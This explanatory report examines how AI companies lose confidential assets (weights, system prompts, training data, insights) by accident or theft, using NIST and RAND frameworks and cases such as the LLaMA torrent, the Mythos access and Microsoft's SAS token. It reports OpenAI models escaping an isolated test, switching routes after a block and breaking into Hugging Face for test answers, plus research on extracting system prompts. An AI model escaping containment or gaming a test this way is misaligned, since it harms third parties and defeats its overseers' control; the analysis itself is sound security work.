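# Protecting AI Assets: Accidental Disclosure and Determined Theft

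## What AI companies need to keep confidential

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold information that competitors, criminals and foreign governments would want. It includes the trained models, the data and instructions that shape them, records of what customers typed, and the research knowledge of the staff. Confidentiality means keeping this information from people who have no right to it. Security engineers treat integrity (nobody has altered the information) and availability (the right people can get at it) as separate problems. Confidentiality can fail through accidental disclosure, when someone entitled to handle an asset exposes it by mistake, or through determined theft, when an adversary picks a target and keeps trying different methods until one works.

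The harm from an accidental disclosure or a theft depends on which asset got out. A company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, but it has no comparable remedy for a leaked finished model.

### The assets and the people who use them

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The servers that answer customers and the machines researchers use to test and retrain models need the weights at all hours, but most of the people involved do not. The US research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the whole file. An engineer can query a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy it.

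A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that a developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes some of its own on a page called *System prompts*. *System prompts* gives the current date and encouragement to format code in a certain way as examples of what they include. Product teams write and revise these prompts, and businesses that build a service on someone else's model write their own.

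Training data is the text, code and images a model learns from. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so much of it was never secret. A company has reason to guard the rest, such as examples it paid experts to write and material it holds under licence. Data engineers and researchers work with this data daily, and outside contractors may too.

Users' conversations consist of the messages and files that customers send and the model's replies. They can contain medical questions, unreleased code or a draft merger agreement. Staff who handle complaints or investigate abuse need to see some of these conversations. If a conversation leaks, the first person harmed is the customer, who had no say in how the company stored it.

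Source code is the programs a company uses to train its models, serve them and build products around them. Most engineers need some of it every day and keep a working copy on their own machines. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or a program into a system, and their value depends entirely on what they give access to.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest to picture because they need not be files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better network design or a new way of cleaning data at scale. Others apply after the main training run or make a finished model cheaper to operate. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already in textbooks.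 Researchers need these insights for their work, as do the engineers who turn techniques into products, and executives hear about them in presentations.

| Asset | Size | Legitimate copies and holders | What an outsider gains | Can the company undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Up to terabytes | Copies on servers; few people need the file itself | A working model, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring | No |
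| System prompt | Up to several thousand words | One text, which goes to the model in every conversation; product staff | The product's rules, and any secret its authors left in the text | Largely, by rewriting it |
| Training data | Terabytes | Data and research teams, contractors; much of it is public anyway | Material for a rival model; private or licensed content | No |
| Users' conversations | Small singly, enormous together | The customer and some company staff | Customers' personal and business secrets | No |
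| Source code | Far smaller than the weights | Most engineers, often with a copy each | How the systems work, where they are weak, and some insights | No, though old code loses value |
| Credential | A line of text | The person or program that uses it | Access to whatever it opens | Yes, by replacing it, except for what someone has already copied |
| Algorithmic insight | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Everyone who works with the technique | The ability to build better or cheaper models | No, though others may discover it independently |

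### What a company can and cannot take back

Replacing a leaked credential makes it useless, but does not undo anything done with it before the replacement, such as copying a database. A leaked system prompt is nearly as easy to deal with. The old text may circulate forever, but it no longer describes the current product once the developer has rewritten the prompt.

Customers' conversations can include personal facts, such as their medical history, that can't be replaced after a leak the way a password can. The company can still warn the affected customers and apologise.

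Leaked weights cannot be recalled either, because a copy works just as well as the original and runs on hardware that the developer does not control and cannot switch off. By early 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that when developers release weights on purpose, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The same is true of stolen weights, although a thief who wants an advantage over others may have good reason not to share them.

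The loss is permanent, but its commercial cost shrinks because building an equally good model keeps getting cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. At that rate, the computing power needed would halve three times in two years, so a competitor could then match the result for about $10 million. This is less reassuring about misuse, because a stolen model that can help its holder do something dangerous can still do so two years later.

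### Why weights can sit on a server and insights cannot

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. A file of several terabytes takes time to move, and the transfer is visible in network traffic. RAND therefore assumed that copying a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, without permission would be relatively easy to monitor or prevent. The company can also restrict where the weights are stored. Even the second of RAND's five security levels requires that weights be kept on servers and never on laptops, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that this rule alone eliminates whole categories of attack on staff computers.

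Even when weights are centralised, the machines that run the model need some connection to the outside world, because customers expect it to answer at any hour. RAND's analysis covers weights in training, in research, in internal use, behind a public interface and on customers' own premises, and each setting needs its own protections. Defenders therefore have a handful of places to watch, which is still easier than watching hundreds.

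Insights are hard to protect because they can exist in several forms at once. The same training recipe may exist as code on a developer's hard drive, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so locking away the document does not protect the other two. Many of the best ideas are also short. Participants in a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 said that somebody could give away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design on which today's language models rest, in a casual conversation at a party or a phone call that a stranger overhears. An idea can also leak when an outsider sees it on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot count on its most important ideas being easy to protect.

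Outsiders can work out some of a model's design by studying its answers, speed and published test scores, even if nobody steals or discloses anything. The general idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was easy to spot this way, but a subtle training technique may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

Weights and insights also differ in what someone who obtains them can do. Someone with the weights of a frontier model has a usable system straight away and needs no research staff. An insight into how to build systems may be useful across several generations of models, but only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled people to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had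 obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained much more usable. A small criminal group would therefore do better with weights, while a well-funded rival laboratory might prefer the insight. A group that cannot use an insight can still sell it to somebody who can.

Although knowing the techniques behind a model doesn't reveal its weights, an expert who has the weights can work out some of the techniques. A leak or theft of the weights therefore also exposes part of the company's research.

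### RAND's case for concentrating on weights

RAND's 2024 study deals only with weights, partly because of the risk if they are stolen. The weights combine everything expensive about making a model, which includes the computing power (thousands of processor-years for GPT-4, and nearly $200 million in reported training costs for Google's Gemini Ultra), the data and the accumulated improvements in method. A rival must assemble all of these to reproduce the model, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. An expert might be able to infer the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves.

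The other reason is that RAND judged weights easier to secure than the alternatives, though still hard. Many people need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. Training data is often public or on sale, in which case the developer doesn't have exclusive control of it.

The risk argument for prioritizing weights concerns the harm a loss would cause, and it is convincing for an adversary who wants a working system at once. The feasibility argument concerns where effort is most effective, so it is weak evidence of how much the other assets matter. RAND described the confidentiality of architecture, data and source code as crucial but outside its study's scope. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. They also treat protecting weights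 as a prerequisite for protecting insights, so their work keeps the earlier priority and extends it.

### Why a system prompt is a weak secret

Companies put effort into system prompts, and some would prefer that rivals did not read them. The prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was 6,973 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words, when researchers obtained it. A model must be given its prompt in order to follow it, which means it can also repeat it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Just Ask* that they recovered system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, judging success mostly by whether separate attempts agreed. In a smaller controlled test, they found that instructions not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6 per cent.

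Some developers no longer keep their prompts secret. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in September that it also publishes past versions, but not the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. The published versions also omit the descriptions of the tools that the model can use. Willison got a list of those descriptions by asking Claude.

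The standard advice to developers is to assume that a system prompt will leak. OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. Training a model not to reveal its prompt helps but doesn't guarantee secrecy, and users can infer many of the rules from what the model refuses to do. In August 2026 OWASP widened the entry and renamed it "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry now also covers developer instructions, policy information and the technical descriptions of tools, and OWASP still advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

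One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits each customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt learns only the amount if the bank's payment system enforces the limit. If only the prompt enforces it, the customer may be able to persuade the chatbot to ignore it, but that weakness existed before the prompt leaked. Similarly, when a prompt containing a database password leaks, the serious loss is the password, which should have been stored where the model could not read it.

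A prompt can still help an attacker, because someone who knows exactly which exceptions a model allows can write requests to fit them. But a developer can't promise to keep the prompt private, so this risk is a reason to build a product that stays safe when its prompt is public.

### Models whose weights are already public

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that people can then study, modify and share the weights, and that the developer cannot recall them. Someone who takes a copy from the developer's own server gets nothing they could not have downloaded. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value, and left these models out of its study.

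A developer that publishes a model's weights still has secrets, including the training data, its customers' conversations, the keys to its servers and any model it has not yet released.

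## Where accidental disclosure ends and theft begins

If a copy of an unreleased model turns up on a stranger's computer, an engineer may have chosen the wrong setting, or a spy may have spent months getting into the company's systems. The file is the same either way, so to tell which happened, the company has to find out how it left and what the people involved were trying to do.

### How NIST separates adversaries from accidents

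The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies that private organisations can also use. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) defines a threat source as anything that can cause a harmful event. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers and data. Accidental sources are people who make errors in their everyday work. NIST also lists structural sources, such as failing equipment and software, and environmental ones, such as floods and power cuts.

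NIST has assessors rate an adversary on three scales, each running from very low to very high. Capability covers expertise and resources. Intent covers what the adversary wants to do and how much it cares about staying hidden. Targeting covers how closely it has studied and singled out the organisation. Assessors rate an accidental source only on range of effects, meaning how much of the organisation the error affects. This difference is reasonable, since an administrator who types the wrong setting has no hostile aim and hasn't picked a target.

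The same harmful event can come from several types of source. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of a hostile flood of traffic, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Someone who sees only that the server is down can't tell which it was, and the same is true of a model file that appears on a public website.

Adversaries also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. An adversary who meets an obstacle may wait, pick a less protected target, bring in more resources or change the method of attack. By contrast, once a company corrects a setting that exposed a file by mistake, that exposure is over, and the engineer who caused it will not look for another way to expose the file.

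### Two definitions and three tests

Accidental disclosure occurs when someone entitled to handle an asset, such as an engineer moving files between servers, mistakenly exposes it to people not meant to have it. The disclosure happens as soon as an outsider could read the file, even if no outsider ever does. A mistake by an intruder does not count, because an intruder has no right to handle the asset.

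Determined theft is the taking of an asset by an adversary who has chosen the target and tries other methods when a defence blocks one. The thief nearly always copies the asset, so the owner still has the original and may not notice. NIST similarly describes an advanced persistent threat as an adversary that pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance, but it reserves the term for adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Determined theft requires neither, because an amateur with one stolen password can be as persistent as a state.

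The two definitions and NIST's distinctions suggest three questions to ask about any loss:

- The disclosure test: did the holder mean to disclose the asset? The holder is whoever had legitimate possession of it just before it got out, and may be an employee, a contractor or a customer.
- The adversary test: did the loss need an adversary? One way to answer is to imagine that nobody wanted the asset. An open folder would still have been open, but a locked server would have stayed locked.
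- The persistence test: would the taker have tried another way if something had blocked them?

The persistence test separates determined theft from opportunistic taking, in which someone takes an asset because they found it exposed and would not have worked to break in. It is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because if the taker succeeded at the first attempt, nobody saw whether they would have kept trying after a failure.

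### Carelessness, leaks and planned releases

Under the definition above, a disclosure can be accidental even if someone was to blame for it. Negligence is a judgement about how much care someone took, and a person can expose a file by mistake after taking great care or none. Carnegie Mellon University's *Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (2010) sorts risky actions by people into inadvertent acts, deliberate acts and inaction. The last category is useful here because failing to act can also be a mistake. A manager who never closes a former contractor's account has made a mistake, even without a slip on any particular day. So when Anthropic described one of its own leaks as "human error, not a security breach", it ruled out an intruder but left open how careful the company had been.

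A deliberate leak differs from an accident because the holder knows the asset will reach outsiders, and from a planned release because the holder has no authority to send it to them. An engineer who posts a model's weights without permission has leaked them, even if someone else at the company has the authority to publish them.

| Event | Did the holder mean to disclose? | Did it need an adversary? | Would the taker have tried another way? |
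|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | No | No | There may be no taker |
| Planned release | Yes, with authority | No | No need to |
| Deliberate leak | Yes, without authority | Only if the holder counts as one | The holder already had the asset |
| Whistleblowing | Yes, to report wrongdoing | No | The holder already had the asset |
| Opportunistic taking | No | No, the asset was already exposed | No |
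| Determined theft | No, unless the thief recruited the holder | Yes | Yes |

The tests do not separate whistleblowing from other deliberate leaks. That distinction depends on why the holder disclosed the information and to whom. US trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who sends a regulator evidence of a concealed safety failure could rely on that protection, but not an employee who posts the model's weights online to make the same point.

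Bribery also makes the categories overlap. If a foreign government pays an engineer to copy a file, the engineer means to disclose it, but the event is still determined theft because an adversary chose the target and used the engineer to get it. A "yes" on the disclosure test therefore rules out an accident but not a theft.

### One open bucket, two finders

Cloud providers store customers' files in containers called buckets, which the customer can make private or public. Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies the weights of an unreleased model into a bucket and leaves it public by mistake. The next morning, a security researcher scanning the internet for open buckets finds it, works out from the file names whose it is, and emails the company. The company makes the bucket private by evening, and the model is still secret.

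Suppose an intelligence service finds the bucket that morning instead, copies the weights and tells nobody. The company discovers the wrong setting during a routine check three months later and corrects it in the same few minutes as before, but by then the service already has the weights.

The two stories have the same cause, down to the engineer and the setting. The disclosure test classifies them the same way because the engineer didn't mean to share anything. The adversary test does too, because the bucket was open whether or not anybody wanted what was in it. An assessor who rated the mistake by its range of effects would also give both the same rating, since each involves one bucket with one set of weights. The stories differ in the capability and intent of whoever reached the bucket first, which NIST has assessors rate only for adversaries. A company that assesses its accidents without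 considering who might be looking for them will underestimate the worst ones.

NIST's method allows for this by letting assessors build a threat scenario, a chronological series of events that may come from more than one source. In the second story, the engineer's accidental disclosure is one event and the intelligence service's theft is another. Each step gets its own description, so assessors don't need to argue over whether the whole incident was an accident or a theft.

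It is still unclear whether the service was targeting this model or took it opportunistically. The service may scan the whole internet and keep whatever looks useful, in which case it would have moved on if the bucket had been private. Or it may have been after this particular model for a year, and would otherwise have tricked an employee out of a password. The company's access log would show the same download in both cases, but a determined thief will want the next model as well, while an opportunist has no particular reason to come back.

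Even when an honest researcher emails the company about the bucket, someone else may have found it earlier. Unless the company kept complete logs, it cannot be sure whether the incident was only an accidental disclosure or also a theft.

### Weights passed on by people who had them

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta published the code for running the models but gave the weight files only to researchers whose applications it approved and who accepted a licence barring commercial use. About a week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights. Someone then proposed on Meta's public code page that Meta add the torrent to its own instructions to save bandwidth. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file on to others, so there was no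 central server to shut down.

Meta did not take up the suggestion. It asked websites to remove copies, citing copyright, and said it would keep sharing its models with researchers. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta criticising how it had released the model, and in July Meta offered the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone, including businesses.

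Meta never publicly named the person behind the torrent of LLaMA's weights. Many researchers had legitimate copies by then and nobody reported a break-in, so the source was likely someone with access. If so, the disclosure test is mostly enough to classify the case as a deliberate leak, since nobody makes and posts a torrent by mistake. The persistence test doesn't apply, because the leaker already had the file and didn't have to get past any defences.

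Meta's own part is harder to classify. It meant the weights for approved researchers and relied only on a licence to keep them from the public. This was a planned release with a weak limit. The limit was arguably careless, but Meta deliberately gave researchers the files themselves rather than just access through a controlled interface.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An account named Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, without explaining where it came from. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own interface. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy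 of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its work or trace a copy. Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader consider attribution, but did not demand that Hugging Face take the file down.

Mensch's description, unlike the LLaMA case, raises the possibility that an employee uploaded a file on purpose while wrongly believing that its maker wouldn't mind. This was still a deliberate leak, though probably a friendly one. The uploader was entitled to handle the file and may have misjudged whether sharing it was allowed, but knew that strangers would download it, because that is what the website is for. The engineer with the open bucket, by contrast, doesn't know that outsiders can read the file. The anonymous account also suggests some doubt about whether Mistral would approve.

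### Guessing the way to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave access only to about 40 organisations, for defensive use. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The forum was a Discord group whose members look for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

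According to press accounts, one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services, and the group guessed where the model was. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past naming practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source tool.

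Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the weights left Anthropic's control. The group could use the model, and Anthropic could in principle end that by closing the access route, but it could not take back anything the model had already produced.

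The disclosure test is hard to apply here because the accounts leave the contractor's part unclear. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) emphasised the guessed web address and noted that the group needed no sophisticated exploit. If anybody who typed the address could have used the model, someone had exposed it by mistake and the group took advantage. SiliconANGLE reported that the group entered with the contractor's credentials. If the system let them in because of those credentials, an insider misused access and the guess only told the group where to use it. Both explanations may be partly true, and in either case Anthropic did not mean to let the group in.

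The evidence on persistence is better, though still second-hand. The group tried several ways in before one worked, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026), which was relaying Bloomberg. If the group both started and succeeded on the day of the announcement, its attempts took hours at most, which is a short campaign. Still, it had picked its target and tried another method when one failed, as the definition of determined theft requires.

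The group's aims were mild by comparison. A member told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc, and they reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites. Tom's Hardware said they built the websites because harmless requests would keep Anthropic from noticing them. On NIST's scales, such a group would score low for capability but nearer the middle for intent, since it wanted to use the company's resources and took care to avoid detection. RAND's five classes of attacker mostly measure capability, which is separate from determination. A weak attacker with an easy target may need only a little determination.

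David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get access, then China already had it. The case resembles that of the open bucket, with hobbyists getting in instead of a researcher. The low obstacle is a good reason to think that a capable state could have got in, but it isn't evidence that one did, and Lindner offered none.

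### An attack that no person intended

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. An autonomous AI agent system ran the whole operation and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face didn't know which model the system used, but it reconstructed events from more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company responded as a victim of determined theft would. It wrote of an attacker and a campaign, brought in outside specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

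Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which some of their usual safeguards had been deliberately reduced. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

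OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a review published in August, described dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also gives unusually good evidence that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. In early July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team closed one route that the agents were using and rebuilt the affected service, but within days the agents had found another way onto the internet. Some agents carried on after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more.

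Investigators usually have to guess what a thief would have done if blocked, but in this case the block happened and the record shows the response. Judged by conduct, this was determined theft, since it involved a chosen target and a change of method. Yet no person chose Hugging Face or wanted its data. For OpenAI, it was an accident in which a test went beyond its limits.

NIST's categories, which date from 2012, have no obvious place for the Hugging Face intrusion. Adversarial sources are people, groups, organisations or states. Accidental sources are individuals who make errors at work, and although OpenAI's staff made errors in isolating the test, those errors alone do not explain the break-in. On a literal reading, the closest match may be a structural source, which includes software that fails in circumstances beyond its expected operating limits. But Hugging Face would then rate the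 event only by its range of effects, as it would a faulty disk. Its defenders needed to know how skilled the intruder was, what it was looking for and whether it would come back, which are the questions NIST asks about adversaries.

The incident also mixed accidental disclosure with theft. Some of the credentials the agents used had been left exposed in public by their owners, so earlier accidental disclosures helped the attack. Later, agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, where other people could read it. Describing each step separately avoids any contradiction.

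Anthropic had a related problem the same month that began with a clearer human mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration fixes the security failure, but a model with that willingness may cause harm again through another security gap.

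### The line in US trade secret law

American law distinguishes between finding a secret and stealing it. Section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code counts nearly any business, scientific or technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Unreleased weights and algorithmic insights can meet both conditions, but weights that a company has published for anyone to download cannot. It is doubtful that a system prompt qualifies if users can get the model to repeat it.

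The three tests don't depend on how careful the owner was, but the first condition does, because it requires reasonable measures to protect the secret. The statute doesn't list which measures count as reasonable. The law can't require perfect measures, because then any successful theft would defeat the owner's claim. A company that carefully restricts access to its weights but gets one setting wrong can argue that it met the standard. A company that routinely leaves weights in public buckets has a much weaker argument and could lose its legal claim against whoever took them.

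A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A rival who works out a training technique by lawfully studying a model's answers has therefore not misappropriated it.

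A separate provision covers accidents, and it does not make finding a secret an offence. It applies to a person who discloses or uses a secret without consent, knowing or having reason to know that it is a trade secret and that knowledge of it came "by accident or mistake". The person must have known this, or had reason to, before a material change in their position. An engineer who built a product on what looked like public information, and only later learned that it had leaked, may therefore have a defence against this provision.

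For the researcher who finds the open bucket, the important difference is between finding the weights and using them. A researcher who emails the owner neither uses the weights for gain nor discloses them to outsiders. A researcher who publishes the weights to embarrass the company would be disclosing them, with every reason to know that the exposure was a mistake.

The intelligence service is in a different position because Section 1831 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly copy or download a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The wording does not require anyone to have bypassed a security measure. But prosecutors would still have to show that the weights were a trade secret, and the defence could cite the open bucket as evidence that they were not. The engineer's mistake might therefore weaken the case against the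 spy, even though it does not excuse the spying.

The statute fits some of the four cases better than others. Meta's licence bound the researchers who received LLaMA, so whoever broke it by posting the weights may have breached a duty. But after the torrent had spread for a few weeks, it would have been hard to argue that the weights were not generally known. Mistral would have struggled to meet the first condition, since Mensch described the leaked model as one the company had "distributed quite openly". The contractor in the Mythos case may have breached a duty of secrecy, but although the group used the model, no one has reported that the group got its weights. A trade secret claim would have to identify the secret information the group had acquired, and laws against unauthorised access to computers seem to fit better.

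The Hugging Face incident is legally the strangest of the four, because the statute depends on what a person knew, and the models are not legal persons. Attention would shift to OpenAI, which learned of the intrusion only after it had ended. If a company in that position later used secrets its model had copied, it might come close to falling under the provision on accident and mistake, although Congress presumably wrote that provision with people in mind.

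### Which tests survive the cases

The disclosure test works if it covers both whether the holder meant to disclose and whether they had the authority to. Intent is enough to rule out an accident in the LLaMA and Mistral cases, but not to distinguish a deliberate leak from a planned release. The Mythos case is unclear under this test only because the facts are unclear, and a full account of what the contractor did would resolve it.

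The adversary test does worst because it depends on what counts as an adversary. NIST defines one as a party that carries out, or intends to carry out, detrimental activities. If that requires malice, the Discord hobbyists and Mistral's enthusiast hardly qualify, OpenAI's models are doubtful, and the test would favor classifying all three cases as accidents. That would be wrong, because in each case somebody or something acted against the owner's wishes, and no mistake by the owner fully explains the loss. The test works better when we drop the word "adversary" and ask whether outsiders could have reached the asset if nobody had acted against the owner's wishes. They could have reached the open bucket, but not the assets in the LLaMA, Mistral and Hugging Face cases. For Mythos, it depends on whether the address alone was enough.

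The persistence test still works in the hardest case because it depends on the intruder's conduct, not on what the intruder wanted or whether it was a person. It doesn't cover people who already hold the asset, such as whoever posted LLaMA. Its main weakness is that an intruder shows persistence only after meeting an obstacle. OpenAI's models and, reportedly, the Discord group met obstacles and tried something else, so their persistence is on record. The intelligence service met no obstacle at the open bucket, so the company that owned the bucket would have to plan its defences without knowing whether the service would have kept trying.

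## Open storage, public defaults and forgotten copies

AI companies have made several real mistakes like the one with the open bucket. In the best-documented cases, someone doing ordinary work, such as sharing a file or publishing an update, put more on the internet than they realised, and an outsider pointed it out.

### A link that opened too much

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft shared image-recognition models on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The page gave a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the problem.

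The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token. Azure customers keep files in a storage account, which has a master key that opens everything in it. A SAS token lets them share files without handing over the key. Whoever creates the token makes three choices:

- The scope can be a single file, a container of files or the whole account.
- The permissions range from reading only to full control, which includes overwriting and deleting.
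- The expiry can be any date, however distant.

The creator's own computer signs these choices with the master key and adds the result to a web address. When somebody opens the address, Azure checks the signature and grants whatever access the token allows. It doesn't check the visitor's identity, so anyone with the link gets the same access.

Microsoft's researchers needed to let people read a few model files, but the token they published gave full control of the whole storage account. The token also exposed backups of two employees' workstations kept in the same account. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

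Full control would also have let a stranger replace the public models with altered versions. The file format allowed a model file to run code when loaded. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have infected everyone who trusted Microsoft's page and used the models.

The token was first set to expire on October 5, 2021, which would have ended the exposure after 15 months. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051. Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on June 22, 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token two days later. By then the link had been public for almost three years, though the backups may have been added to the account after the token was created.

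Administrators had little chance of noticing the exposure in Azure. The storage account still looked private in its settings, and Azure had no record of the token because it was created on a user's own computer. Microsoft also scans its public code for leaked credentials. Microsoft (2023) said that this system had detected the link, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

Microsoft said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported that anyone else had used it, but this is limited reassurance. Azure customers have to turn on detailed access logs for each storage account and pay extra for them, and neither company said whether such logs covered the three years.

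Other teams made the same kind of mistake. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes another token with excessive permissions, this time in the download link for PC Manager, a Microsoft program for maintaining Windows computers.

### Buckets and databases without a lock

Anyone can access an open bucket without a token. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service for using other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a bucket open on Azure. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) gives the total as 17.6 million files.

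Images, video and audio made up about 98 per cent of the 22.72 terabytes. The most sensitive material took up far less space. It included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves. Someone could have downloaded only the chats, which would have been much harder to spot than 22 terabytes leaving the system.

Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The chatbot's users may never have heard of 302.ai. The developers of the underlying models could not have protected the users' messages, because the files were in 302.ai's storage.

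The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews researchers found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded them. They thought the bucket had probably been opened by accident but couldn't be certain. The reports do not say how long it had been open.

WotNot, which provides chatbots to businesses, explained a similar leak more fully. It said it had changed the access rules on a storage bucket "to accommodate a specific use case" and then failed to check who could reach the contents. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* reports that the exposed files included identity documents, CVs and medical records. A company that checks its buckets only when it creates them would miss this kind of change.

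Databases can be open in the same way. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, Wiz found that the Chinese company had left users' chat histories and other sensitive information exposed (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

Finding an open database takes little skill, because specialised search engines list devices and servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an AI app maker whose database appeared in these listings in mid-February and stayed open for months. Anyone who looked it up could have taken over users' accounts and read their chats.

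### When public is the default

A company can also expose files without changing any setting. Anthropic did this in March 2026 with its content management system, the software it used to write and publish web pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them.

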